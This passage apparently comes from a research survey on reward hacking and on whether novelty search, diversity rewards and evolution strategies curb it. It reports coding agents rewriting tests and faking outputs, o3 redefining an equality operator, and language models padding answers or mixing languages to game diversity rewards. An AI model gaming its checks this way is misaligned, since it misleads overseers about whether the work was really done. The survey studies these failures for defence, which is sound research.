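All of these methods would accept the program that deleted GenProg's target files, because it got full marks on every test case. No correct program could dominate it, and lexicase would never remove it. It would meet any limit on failed tests, pass a correctness gate and receive any bonus for speed. Khalifa and colleagues list similar behaviour in coding agents, which rewrite test cases, fake outputs or change the definition of the problem.

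Using several evaluators for the same quality helps if they make different mistakes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) scored answers with several reward models and optimised conservatively, so that a high score from one model was not enough. This always reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance. But Li and colleagues point out that reward models trained in similar ways share systematic errors, and their own gate depends on at least one reward having no shortcut.

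An additional criterion stops an exploit only if the exploit fails to meet it. A limit on thickness would have ruled out the evolved lens that was more than twenty metres thick, but nobody had thought to set one.

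## Rewarding novelty and diversity

Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Abandoning Objectives* that raising the score for an ambitious goal often leads a search away from that goal, even when the score measures the right thing. They therefore dispute an assumption behind better tests, extra objectives and hard limits, which is that a search that keeps raising its score will eventually reach the goal. They argue that a search can sometimes do better by ignoring the goal and looking for new kinds of behaviour.

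Rewarding novelty is a remedy for deception, where improving a correct score leads the search to a dead end. It doesn't close gaps in the measure. A search that ignores the score avoids deception, but it may still run in a faulty simulator, and someone still has to define what counts as new behaviour. Later methods combined the score with diversity. Since 2025, several groups have also rewarded language models for giving diverse answers, and some of the models learned to exploit that reward.

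### The argument against objectives

Lehman and Stanley illustrate deception with a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around a person's fingers when they pull. To get free, the person first has to push their fingers further in. A score that rewarded distance between the fingers would match the goal but penalise the move needed to reach it.

Stepping stones are the intermediate states on the way to a goal. A designer who knows them can reward each in turn, but for an ambitious goal they may be impossible to work out in advance. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* goes further and claims that the more ambitious the objective, the less information its score gives about which direction to search.

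Evolutionary researchers already had many defences against dead ends. Some keep the population varied by making similar candidates compete mainly with each other. Others split the objective into several, or evolve the tests in competition with the solutions. One method rewards candidates for having an unusual fitness score instead of a high one. Lehman and Stanley agree that these defences often help, but object that most still rely on the objective for direction. If the objective is uninformative enough, all of these defences may fail.

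The argument depends partly on a loose definition of deception. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't reach the goal in a reasonable time, so almost any failure of a sensible search counts. They acknowledge that this differs from the original technical definition, which concerned how small pieces of a solution combine. They also report that some researchers thought deception received too much attention, while another concluded that every challenging problem contains some.

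The idea for an alternative came from Picbreeder, a platform where people breed pictures by choosing the ones they like as parents. Lehman and colleagues describe how Stanley, one of its creators, was breeding pictures from one that looked like an alien face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and now looked like the wheels of a car. He soon had a recognisable car. Someone trying to breed a car from the start would have had little reason to select an alien face. The story provides little evidence about automatic search because a person chose the parents throughout, but the experience led Stanley to an algorithm that he and Lehman could test.

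### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2008) first described novelty search in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*. It keeps the usual cycle of selection and mutation but replaces the fitness score with a measure of how unusual a candidate's behaviour is.

The designer first chooses a behaviour description, a short list of numbers that summarises what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, this can be the coordinates of the place where it stopped. The algorithm compares each candidate's description with those of the current population and with an archive of earlier behaviours. It finds the k nearest ones, μ₁ to μ_k, and calculates the average distance to them:

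ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ)

Candidates with a high ρ become parents, and those that are novel enough also join the archive. If k is 3, a robot that stops 2, 3 and 4 units from its nearest neighbours scores 3, while one that stops 20, 25 and 30 units away scores 25, even if it is further from the exit. The archive stops the search from returning to places it has already explored, much as a hall of fame helps keep co-evolving populations from cycling through old strategies.

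Lehman and Stanley give two reasons why a search for novelty often doesn't wander forever. Many different programs produce the same behaviour, such as getting stuck against the same wall, so there are far fewer behaviours to explore than programs. The number of simple behaviours is also limited, so once the search has used them up, it has to find more complex ones.

One experiment compared fitness-based search with novelty search on simulated robots controlled by evolving neural networks. Fitness-based search rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal, and novelty search rewarded them for finishing somewhere new. In the harder of two mazes, dead ends brought robots near the goal but a wall blocked the way, and the real route first led away from the goal. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 for fitness-based search. Fitness-based search rewarded robots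 for ending up in the dead ends because these were close to the goal, while novelty search stopped rewarding a dead end once several robots had finished there.

The maze suited novelty search partly because it was enclosed, so a search that keeps finding new stopping places will probably reach the goal eventually. The description of behaviour also helped by leaving out most of what the robots did but keeping the one fact that mattered for the task. Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search kept its advantage when they used descriptions with more dimensions. In a second task, it also evolved two-legged walkers that went significantly further than those selected for distance. Lehman and Stanley still call the method "not a panacea".

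### Minimal criteria and MAP-Elites

If a maze had no walls, a robot could keep earning rewards for novelty by driving farther away. *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* proposes a restriction based on nature, where organisms live in many different ways but all must survive and reproduce. In minimal criteria novelty search, a candidate is rewarded for novelty only if it meets a basic requirement. Candidates that meet it compete on novelty alone, so exceeding the requirement brings no further reward.

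A minimal criterion works like a hard limit, and the designer has to decide how strict to make it. If it is too strict, no early candidate meets it and there are none to select from, while a criterion that is too lax excludes very little.

*Minimal Criterion Coevolution (2017)* evolves mazes together with the agents that navigate them, without the behaviour description or the archive. Each side has to meet a minimal criterion with respect to the other. One run produced a wide range of mazes and successful routes through them. AC/DC's minimum standards for language models and tasks work similarly.

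MAP-Elites, the best-known quality-diversity method, keeps the score but limits which candidates compete. It divides the space of behaviour descriptions into cells and stores the best candidate found in each. The algorithm repeatedly picks a stored candidate, mutates it, scores the offspring and finds the cell that matches the offspring's behaviour. It stores the offspring there if the cell is empty or holds a candidate with a lower score.

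A slow hopping robot therefore survives alongside a fast running one if the two belong to different cells, and a descendant of the hopper may later take the runner's cell. This keeps stepping stones that a search for the single fastest robot would discard. The number of cells grows quickly as the description gains dimensions. With five steps per dimension, two dimensions give 25 cells and six give 15,625. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is a serious problem when each cell has to hold a large neural network.

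### Exploiting the behaviour description

A behaviour description is also a measure, so it can have gaps. In one of Hedayatian and colleagues' test tasks, a simulated four-legged robot called Ant had to learn to move. The description recorded the fraction of time that each foot touched the ground. A robot can vary this by standing still with different feet on the ground. Ant also earned a bonus for surviving, so robots that stood still collected some reward.

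The researchers normally discarded any robot that scored less than 10 per cent of the best score before measuring a population's diversity. On Ant, motionless robots passed this filter because of a gap in the score, and they counted as diverse because the description missed their lack of movement and registered only their different foot patterns. The researchers therefore raised the threshold to 25 per cent.

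Their own method, RePPO, has no cells. It trains a small population of neural networks with PPO, a policy gradient method, and pushes apart those that behave alike. The objective it starts from is

S = Σᵢ fᵢ − Σ_{i<j} √(fᵢfⱼ) exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖² / ℓ²)

where fᵢ is the quality of network i, bᵢ is its behaviour description and ℓ sets how far apart two behaviours must be before the penalty fades. The first sum rewards quality. The second penalises each pair of good networks that behave alike.

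Under this formula, the total can rise when the networks get worse. Suppose four networks behave identically and each has quality f. The first sum is 4f, but each of the six pairs has a penalty of f, so the total is −2f. Making every network worse then raises the total towards zero. Hedayatian and colleagues found that this made training extremely unstable and led to degenerate behaviour that the networks couldn't easily recover from. In RePPO, they therefore kept the task reward at full strength and capped the strength of the diversity term.

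With those changes, RePPO helped networks avoid a dead end in the video game Seaquest. Every network trained by ordinary PPO patrolled near the sea floor. RePPO pushed some networks towards shallower water, and in four of five repetitions its best network stayed just below the surface and outscored every network trained by ordinary PPO. Diversity overcame deception here in policy-gradient training, but there was no evidence that it affected exploits.

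### Finding loopholes with MAP-Elites

Two robot experiments in Lehman and colleagues' collection suggest that diversity methods are good at finding loopholes. In one, MAP-Elites searched for ways to use a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. In the normal set-up, the arm learned to grasp the box and even to throw it into a basket. The researchers then disabled the gripper so it could not open or close, expecting the arm to push the box clumsily. MAP-Elites found a way to hit the box so that the impact forced the gripper open and the fingers closed around the box. The arm could then carry it to many positions.

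In the other, Antoine Cully's team wanted a six-legged robot to recover from damage, such as a broken leg, in under two minutes. They used MAP-Elites in simulation to collect many ways of walking, so that the damaged robot could find one that still worked. The behaviour description contained the fraction of time that each foot touched the ground. The team expected the cell where all six fractions were zero to stay empty, since a robot can hardly walk without its feet. MAP-Elites filled it with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The measurement left out the first few tenths of a second, so the robot's starting position didn't count as contact.

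Lehman and colleagues classify the elbow walk as a valid solution because the team needed a robot that could still move when all its feet were useless. If the robot had been carrying a camera on its back, the same gait would have been an exploit. The gripper case is closer to an exploit because it defeated the restriction the researchers had imposed.

The design of MAP-Elites favours finding such behaviour, because the algorithm looks for a candidate to fill every cell, including those that no ordinary method can reach, and keeps strange candidates that score worse than the best normal one. A search for the fastest gait would probably have discarded the elbow walk. But ordinary evolution finds workarounds too. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving controllers to move a simulated robot arm to a target, but a bug had disabled the arm's main motor. Evolution took five times as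 long as usual, but it found a controller that whipped the elbow back and forth until the whole robot turned. Nobody ran MAP-Elites and an ordinary search on the same faulty simulator, so these cases can't show how much better MAP-Elites is at finding faults.

Designers could still use this tendency to test an evaluator before training on it. Software testing provides a precedent. After Feldt's aircraft controllers exploited a number overflow, the experience led to theories about using evolution to find bugs, which helped start the field of search-based software engineering.

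For a coding evaluator, the behaviour description might record how many source files the agent changed, how long its program was and how long the program ran. The designer could then look for high scores in cells where no honest solution should fall, such as full marks for an agent that changed no source code. This is the same reasoning as in *ImpossibleBench*, where any pass on an impossible task revealed cheating. Even if every cell could contain an honest solution, the designer could inspect the best candidate from each cell, and these would be more varied than the highest scorers overall.

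The test would find only flaws that show up in the chosen dimensions. When o3 redefined the equality operator, its solution could have changed as many files as an honest one and been about as long. The archive would then have put both in the same cell and kept only the one with the higher score. Filling the archive also takes many evaluations, each of which can be a long session with a coding agent. It is unclear whether this approach would work better than the repeated attacks and repairs that Zeng and colleagues used.

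### Language models that pad their answers

Reinforcement learning tends to make a language model's answers more alike. In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a model with GRPO and asked it 100 times to recommend a city to visit. It recommended Tokyo 97 times and New York three times.

Their method, DQO, adds a reward for diversity within each group of answers. A separate model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. DQO puts the similarities between all the embeddings into a matrix L and rewards the group for

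Σᵢ r(x, yᵢ) + α log det(L + I)

where r is the ordinary reward for answer yᵢ to prompt x, α is the weight on diversity and I is the identity matrix. The usual KL penalty also applies. The determinant of L is the square of the volume that the embeddings span, so it is large when they point in different directions.

For two answers with similarity c, det(L) is 1 − c². If the answers are identical, the determinant is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, which would overwhelm any reward for quality. Adding the identity matrix I to L changes the determinant to 4 − c². The diversity term then ranges only from log 3, or 1.10, for identical answers to log 4, or 1.39, for unrelated ones.

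Chen and colleagues also tried a simpler measure, the average distance between pairs of answers. The table shows what each version recommended in 100 attempts.

| Training | Number of cities | Most frequent recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no diversity reward | 2 | Tokyo 97, New York 3 |
| Average distance between pairs | 4 | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37 |
| Determinant | 11 | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19 |

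The average distance between pairs is high when the answers form two widely separated clusters, which is roughly what the model produced. The determinant is close to zero in that case because the embeddings within each cluster are nearly the same. Using the determinant therefore removed one way to score high on diversity without producing varied answers.

The researchers found another gap when they trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it for a correct final answer. The model learned to solve the problem first and then add irrelevant text to make its answers look diverse. In one answer, it correctly worked out that a girl had 110 coins, then added a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of five. The checker tested only the final answer, while the embedding covered the whole text, so the model could write anything after the answer without losing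 the reward for correctness.

Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this by multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between the prompt and the answer, so that irrelevant text would earn less. The model then wrote padding that resembled the prompt. On a problem about how many hours a man called Bobby spent on lunches and breaks, the model answered correctly, then made up and solved another problem about how long Bobby walked his dog.

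Replacing the answer checker with a reward model that judged the whole response stopped the padding. DQO then solved 76.3 per cent of the problems in one attempt, compared with 76.8 per cent for GRPO, and 91.2 per cent within ten attempts, compared with 87.9 per cent. But an exact checker is usually the main reason to train on mathematics, and the learned reward model that replaced it may have exploitable biases of its own. Chen and colleagues list the need for a reward model as a limitation. They show an example of each exploit but don't say how often either occurred.

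The results were also sensitive to the balance between the two rewards. On a set of general instructions, reducing the weight of I from 1 to 0.1 made the answers much more varied but cut the average quality score from 6.56 to 3.44.

### Rewarding diversity only in correct answers

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, introduced DIVER, which adds a diversity reward to GRPO. They tried two measures. Textual diversity is low when an answer shares many word sequences with the rest of its group. Equational diversity is the fraction of an answer's formulas that appear in no other answer in the group. The reward for answer i is

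rᵢ′ = rᵢ + λ dᵢ Iᵢ

where rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, dᵢ is its diversity, and Iᵢ is 1 only if the answer is correct. Hu and colleagues also cap dᵢ and gradually reduce λ during training.

Of the four versions tested, only the one that limited the diversity reward to correct answers worked well. When all answers or only wrong ones could earn the reward, answers became extremely long and test accuracy fell sharply, because the model earned more diversity reward by writing longer answers. A length penalty stopped the growth but left accuracy poor.

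GRPO's arithmetic helps to explain this, as it did with brevity rewards. If all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, the most unusual ones get a large positive advantage, however small λ is. With the limit in place, all eight get the same reward and the problem has no effect on training.

Hu and colleagues also give a proof that their diversity reward can't change which policy is best. The proof relies on a standard technique in which each step's reward is the resulting change in diversity. These changes have to cancel out by the end of the answer for the best policy to stay the same, but by their formula they add up to the diversity of the finished answer, so two correct answers can earn different totals. Their experiment is better evidence than the proof because it shows how much the reward can change what the model learns.

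On six sets of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with both diversity measures averaged 43.1, compared with 40.7 for a version of GRPO that already encourages exploration. On three tests in other subjects, it scored 58.8, compared with 55.2. The benefit was often larger when the model had many attempts at each problem. On the 2025 AIME competition, a version of DIVER solved 50 per cent of the problems within 32 attempts, 6.7 percentage points more than the next best method.

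Limiting the reward to correct answers would not by itself have stopped the padding that Chen and colleagues saw, since the padded answers were correct. The cap and the falling λ may have made padding less worthwhile in DIVER, but Hu and colleagues didn't test their separate effects on padding.

The G²RL method in *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) measures novelty inside the model instead of in the text. For each answer, it calculates the direction in which the answer would push the model's final layer. An answer is novel if its direction differs from those of the other answers in the group, especially the successful ones. Novelty increases the reward for a correct answer and the penalty for a wrong one. A wrong answer that resembles the correct ones receives a smaller penalty than a very different one, because it may be nearly right.

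A 4-billion-parameter model trained with G²RL solved 20.1 per cent of the 2025 AIME problems in one attempt, compared with 10.0 per cent for GRPO and 17.5 per cent for the best alternative. Like DIVER, G²RL gives no bonus for strange wrong answers. It might still reward padding, because it averages the direction over every token, including any that follow the answer. Liang and colleagues report accuracy but do not count exploits.

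### A quality gate and penalties

*Forty Shades of Blue (2026)* describes MoDA, a method for open-ended tasks that have no exact checker, such as creative writing. During training, the model answers each prompt under six numbered roles, assigned by plain instructions such as "You are role 1". Each answer gets a diversity reward based on its distance from the most similar of the other five, so a single outlier can't raise the diversity reward for the rest of the group. When users leave out the role, the model gives one ordinary answer.

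The reward for an answer is

r = λ_q r_qual + λ_d g d + r_len + r_lang + r_fmt

where r_qual is a reward for quality, d is the diversity reward, and g is a gate that is 1 if the answer is good enough and 0 if it isn't. The last three terms are penalties for excessive length, for replying in the wrong language, and for bad formatting or mentioning the role.

The gate's threshold depends on the prompt. Before training, a reward model scores five answers from the original model. The threshold is the lowest of these scores plus α times the difference between the highest score and the average. If the five scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × 3, or 3.5. An answer can earn the full diversity reward even if it scores below the original model's average of 5.

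When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades and the original model gave 18. The researchers also tested the method with parts removed. The version trained only on the diversity reward gave the most varied answers but had the lowest accuracy, which collapsed completely when the model used the roles. When the quality and diversity rewards were added together without a gate, a small weight on diversity had little effect, and large weights reduced accuracy when the model used the roles. The language penalty was necessary in some cases. Without it, the model made its answers appear diverse by mixing languages, and quality fell.

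The table shows results on NoveltyBench, a test of varied writing that the researchers did not use for training. Higher numbers are better in every column.

| Model | Diversity before | Diversity after | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning before answering | 0.224 | 0.470 | 4.58 | 5.47 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 0.258 | 0.800 | 4.90 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.312 | 0.392 | 4.80 | 6.17 |
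| GLM-4-9B | 0.408 | 0.521 | 4.14 | 2.70 |

Diversity rose in all four cases, but quality fell in two of them. GLM-4-9B had learned an exploit that the gate and the penalties did not prevent. The reward model gave long answers higher scores, so GLM-4-9B added needless openings such as "As a model..." even to short ones. Removing these openings raised its quality score from 2.74 to 3.30, recovering about 40 per cent of the loss. The length penalty was the same for every prompt, so it did little to discourage a few extra words when a short answer was enough. The researchers suggest a penalty that adapts to the prompt, or a different reward model.

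Hedayatian and colleagues had a milder version of the same difficulty when they used RePPO to train populations of five language models on mathematics. They described each model's behaviour by how much its correct solutions used program code, explicit checking, mathematical notation and structured formatting. The models developed styles so distinct that a simple classifier could match a solution to the model that wrote it more than 80 per cent of the time, and their accuracy in mathematics fell by only about one percentage point. But the models differed mostly in how they presented solutions, not in how they solved the problems, and together they solved no more problems than a population trained without the diversity term. The behaviour description rewarded these differences but didn't measure the diversity that would have been most useful.

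### Exploration and exploits

These experiments show wider exploration but not fewer exploits of the original evaluator. They measure accuracy, success over many attempts and the variety of the answers. The diversity reward itself encouraged most of the exploits that the researchers mention, such as padding, very long answers and mixed languages. The gates and penalties made some of these less common, but ordinary training on correctness might never have caused them.

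Most of the mathematics experiments also used a checker that compares the final answer with a known one. This checker gives a model fewer ways to cheat than a test suite that an agent can read or edit, so even if a method can reduce exploits, the reduction might not have been visible in these experiments.

A diversity reward could either encourage or discourage exploits. Suppose a group contains six similar honest solutions, one exploit that the evaluator accepts and one failure. Without a diversity reward, GRPO gives the exploit and each honest solution the same advantage, +0.38. Now suppose that accepted answers also earn a diversity bonus, as in DIVER, and that it is 0.1 for each honest solution and 0.4 for the exploit because it is so unusual. The exploit's advantage rises to +1.02, while that of each honest solution falls to +0.26. Restricting the bonus to accepted answers doesn't prevent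 this, because the evaluator accepts the exploit.

If the exploit has already spread to six of the eight answers and only one honest solution remains, the same bonus favours the honest one by the same amount. A diversity reward may therefore help a new exploit become established but make it harder for that exploit to take over completely. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much the exploits resemble one another and how the diversity measure treats them.

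Researchers could test this on Deng and colleagues' programming problems, which have known loopholes. They could train the same model with and without a diversity reward, then compare when exploits first become common and how many honest solutions remain at the end of training.

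## Whether evolution strategies exploit rewards less than policy gradients

Most of the practices so far change the tests or the score, but one could instead leave the reward alone and change the algorithm that learns from it. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained language models with evolution strategies instead of a policy gradient method such as GRPO. In one very small experiment, GRPO sometimes exploited the reward and evolution strategies did not. They argue that evolution strategies are inherently less prone to exploiting rewards, but so far this rests on that experiment, and evolution strategies have exploited rewards elsewhere.

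### How evolution strategies work

An evolution strategy keeps one model and tries out slightly altered copies of it. At each step, the program draws N lists of random numbers, ε₁ to ε_N, with one number for every parameter in the model. It multiplies each list by a small noise scale σ and adds it to the current parameters θ, which gives N copies. Each copy answers the training questions and earns a reward. The program turns the rewards into standardised scores Z₁ to Z_N, as GRPO does with a group of answers. It then discards the copies and updates the original model:

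θ_new = θ + α × (1/N) Σₙ Zₙ εₙ

where α sets the size of the step. Suppose there are two copies, and for one particular parameter the first copy's random number is +1.2 and the second's is −0.4. If the first copy earns 1 and the second earns 0, their standardised scores are +1 and −1, and the parameter moves by α × (1.2 + 0.4)/2, or 0.8α. The model thus moves towards the noise that did well and away from the noise that did badly.

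The program never computes a gradient, which saves a lot of memory. Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies for models with billions of parameters. Earlier studies had used 10,000 or more for models with only millions, so researchers had assumed that the method could not work on the larger ones.

The two methods also explore differently. GRPO keeps the parameters fixed while the model writes an answer, and samples each token at random. If a token that starts an exploit has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each of 100 positions, it appears in almost 10 per cent of answers. Qiu and colleagues' version of evolution strategies instead adds random noise only to the parameters of each copy of the model. Each copy always writes its most likely next token, so it uses the exploit only if the noise has made that token the most likely one. Qiu and colleagues suggest that GRPO's token-by-token sampling makes it more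 likely to find an exploit by chance.

### Rewarding short answers

Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions briefly, using either GRPO or evolution strategies. The reward depended on how short the answers were, not directly on whether they were correct. Both methods used 30 answers per question at each of 1,000 steps, and they ran each setting four times.

Models trained using GRPO with no KL penalty, or with a penalty weight β of 0.01, sometimes learned to write a few nonsense symbols in place of words. Higher values of β prevented this. Models trained using evolution strategies never did this, although they had no KL penalty. The table gives means and standard deviations for the settings with an average reward above 0.85.

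| Method | Setting | Reward | KL divergence from the original model | Nonsense symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | In some runs |
| GRPO | β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | In some runs |
| GRPO | β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | None |
| GRPO | β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | None |
| Evolution strategies | σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | None |
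| Evolution strategies | σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | None |

Evolution strategies earned as much reward as GRPO while changing the model's outputs less, and their results varied far less between runs. The first two rows leave out the runs that produced nonsense, so they make GRPO look better than it was. That may be why the KL divergence is lowest in the row with no penalty, where it should have been highest.

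Four runs are too few to show that a method is safe. If evolution strategies had a one in four chance of learning the exploit in each run, all four runs would still be clean 32 per cent of the time, and all eight runs across both settings would be clean 10 per cent of the time. The task was also tiny, with eight test questions and only two training questions, one asking for 3 + 5 and the other asking whether penguins can fly if all birds can. The researchers counted an answer as reward hacking only if it contained nonsense symbols, so a short wrong answer in ordinary words would not have counted.

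Poor tuning or implementation of GRPO could also explain part of the difference. GRPO earned high rewards only when the learning rate was high and the KL penalty low, and those settings often damaged the model. The ICML 2026 version of *Evolution Strategies at Scale* repeats the conciseness result and adds stronger GRPO implementations on another task, Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. For the smallest Qwen model, a better implementation raised GRPO's accuracy from 0.5 to 13.0 per cent, close to the 14.4 per cent that evolution strategies achieved. The implementation might also affect how often GRPO learns an exploit.

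### The average over nearby models

Qiu and colleagues' main explanation comes from Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*. A policy gradient method looks for a single set of parameters that earns a high reward. An evolution strategy looks for a set whose noisy copies earn a high reward on average:

J(θ) = E[ f(θ + σε) ]

where f is the reward and the average runs over the random noise ε. If an exploit works only at very precise parameter values, most of the copies around it will fail, and the average will be low.

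Suppose an evolution strategy trains a model with one parameter by testing copies with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ added to it. An exploit earns a reward of 1 but works only if the parameter is within 0.1σ of the right value. When the copies are centred on that value, about 8 per cent fall within this range, so the exploit's average reward is 0.08. An honest solution that earns 0.7 and works within 2σ succeeds in 95 per cent of copies, for an average reward of 0.67. The evolution strategy would therefore favour the honest solution, while a method that maximises the reward at a single point would favour the exploit.

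Lehman, Chen and colleagues tested part of this on simulated humanoid walkers controlled by networks with about 167,000 parameters. They added random noise to the parameters of walkers that had similar skill but were trained with different methods. Walkers trained with evolution strategies kept significantly more of their performance than those trained with TRPO, a policy gradient method, or with a genetic algorithm. The experiment measured robustness to parameter noise and did not involve exploits. The researchers left open whether networks trained with evolution strategies would also cope better with other kinds of noise, such as changes in the environment.

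The effect also depends on σ. In toy problems with two parameters, evolution strategies avoided narrow peaks when σ was large, but behaved much like ordinary gradient ascent when σ was very small. A large σ can also cause trouble, because the method keeps the model at the centre of the cloud of copies. On a landscape shaped like a ring around a hole, most of the copies landed on the ring, so the search settled in the middle of the hole, where the score was lowest. Nobody has measured whether the σ of 0.001 or 0.0015 in the conciseness experiment is large enough to affect how a language model exploits its reward.

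### Exploits that survive noise

The argument fails if the exploit is robust to parameter noise. If the exploit in the one-parameter example still worked when noise moved the parameter by up to two σ, it would score 0.95 on average and easily beat the honest solution. Like the varied test conditions Jakobi used for robots, parameter noise removes only exploits that depend on what the designer varies.

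Many exploits are plausibly robust to noise in the parameters. In their 2018 collection, Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the intended task. They also describe robots that Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved to drive towards a light. Many of the robots reached it by spinning in loops rather than by steering smoothly, as a well-known design does. Spinning controllers occupied a very large part of the space of possible controllers, while smooth ones required a delicate balance and occupied a tiny part. Spinning was a legitimate solution, but an exploit could also occupy a large part of the space. Producing nonsense symbols may require precise parameter values, but a program that exits at once, or an agent that deletes a test file, does one simple thing that may survive considerable noise.

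A robust exploit would also strongly affect the update. Suppose one of 30 copies edits the tests on every problem and gets a reward of 1, while the others all get 0.2. That copy's standardised score is about +5.4. If α is half of σ, as in the conciseness experiment, that copy's term alone moves the model about 9 per cent of the way towards it. The exploit would then be more likely to appear among the next 30 copies.

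Researchers could easily test the population-average argument directly by taking a model that has learned an exploit under GRPO, making copies with noise added at the usual σ, and counting how many still use the exploit. They could do the same with a model that solves the problems without exploiting the reward. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they lack direct evidence for a related part of their explanation, that parameter noise smooths a jagged reward landscape.

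### Two exploits in Q*bert

The best-known exploit in a modern neural network trained by evolution strategies comes from *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018), which trained networks with 1.7 million parameters to play eight Atari games. One of these was Q*bert, in which the player hops between platforms. At each step, the algorithm tested 798 noisy copies of the network and moved the network towards a weighted average of the best 50.

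The evolution strategy found two tricks in Q*bert. In one, the player jumped off the edge when an enemy was right behind it, and the enemy followed and died. Chrabaszcz and colleagues explain that the points for the enemy earned back the lost life, so the player could repeat the trick indefinitely. The 2018 collection instead attributes it to a known bug that stopped the game from counting the death. The second trick was certainly a bug, and the game's original developers had not known about it. After the player finished the first level in a particular way, the game did not move on to the next one, but the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million.

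This shows that an evolution strategy can learn an exploit that depends on a precise sequence of moves. The exploit was also unreliable, and the same network scored poorly in 22 of 30 test games with slightly different starts. The researchers found a similar lack of robustness in other games, so evolution strategies don't reliably produce players that tolerate changes in the environment, even if they produce players that tolerate parameter noise.

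However, Q*bert is an imperfect test of the population-average argument, because this algorithm used only 50 of the 798 copies at each step and gave the best one about 8 per cent of the weight. The search could therefore move towards an exploit that worked in the best copy but failed in nearly all the others. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also ran the OpenAI algorithm that Qiu and colleagues adapted, which uses every copy. Its best average score in Q*bert was 12,775, and it did not find the million-point bug in three runs. That fits the argument but could easily be luck, since the other algorithm found the bug in only one of its three runs.

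The experiment also can't show that evolution strategies exploit games more than policy gradients do. Reinforcement learning researchers sometimes cap the reward for each event, but Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained on the full game score. They report that this led their players to pursue high-value events, sometimes at the expense of the game's main objective. A policy gradient method trained on full scores might have done the same.

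### Forgetting

Later comparisons examined how evolution strategies affect the rest of a model. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared Qiu and colleagues' implementation of evolution strategies with GRPO on two small models and four reasoning tasks, using a different GRPO implementation from Qiu's. GRPO did slightly better on nearly all of them, usually by three or four percentage points. Abdi's and Qiu's groups disagree about which method is better on Countdown.

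| Model | Source | Evolution strategies | Best GRPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 27.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

Abdi and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, an older common-sense benchmark. Its HellaSwag score held steady under GRPO, but under evolution strategies it fell by about 10 per cent from its peak. The Countdown score stopped improving at around 200 steps, and the HellaSwag score kept falling long after that. After 500 steps, evolution strategies had moved the parameters about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had.

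In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) used evolution strategies and GRPO, both without a KL penalty, to train a newer model, Qwen3-4B, on four tasks one after another. With evolution strategies limited to 100 steps per task, the two methods reached similar accuracy on those tasks but changed the model in very different ways.

| After all four tasks | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
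|---|---|---|
| Distance the parameters moved | 173 | 1.84 |
| Parameters left almost unchanged | 2.1% | 87.7% |
| Change on MMLU (general knowledge) | −3.7 points | +0.8 points |
| Change on IFEval (following instructions) | +2.2 points | −1.3 points |

Hoy and colleagues explain the long distances as a random walk. Most directions in parameter space have no effect on the reward, so the update adds only noise along them. After T steps with d parameters and N copies, the squared distance should be about α²Td/N. With α at 0.00075, 100 steps, about four billion parameters and 30 copies, the squared distance is about 7,500, which gives a distance of about 87. The measured distance after the first task was 87.28. By the same formula, using 100 times as many copies would cut the distance to a tenth.

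These results limit what can be concluded from the low KL divergence in the conciseness experiment. Hoy and colleagues also found that, after the first task, evolution strategies had changed the model's outputs on that task less than GRPO had (0.21 against 0.38). But later training with evolution strategies changed outputs on other tasks much more than GRPO did. Training on mathematics shifted the model's chemistry answers by 0.62 on average, compared with 0.01 under GRPO, though the figures varied a lot between runs. They conclude that the KL advantage of evolution strategies "is not universal".

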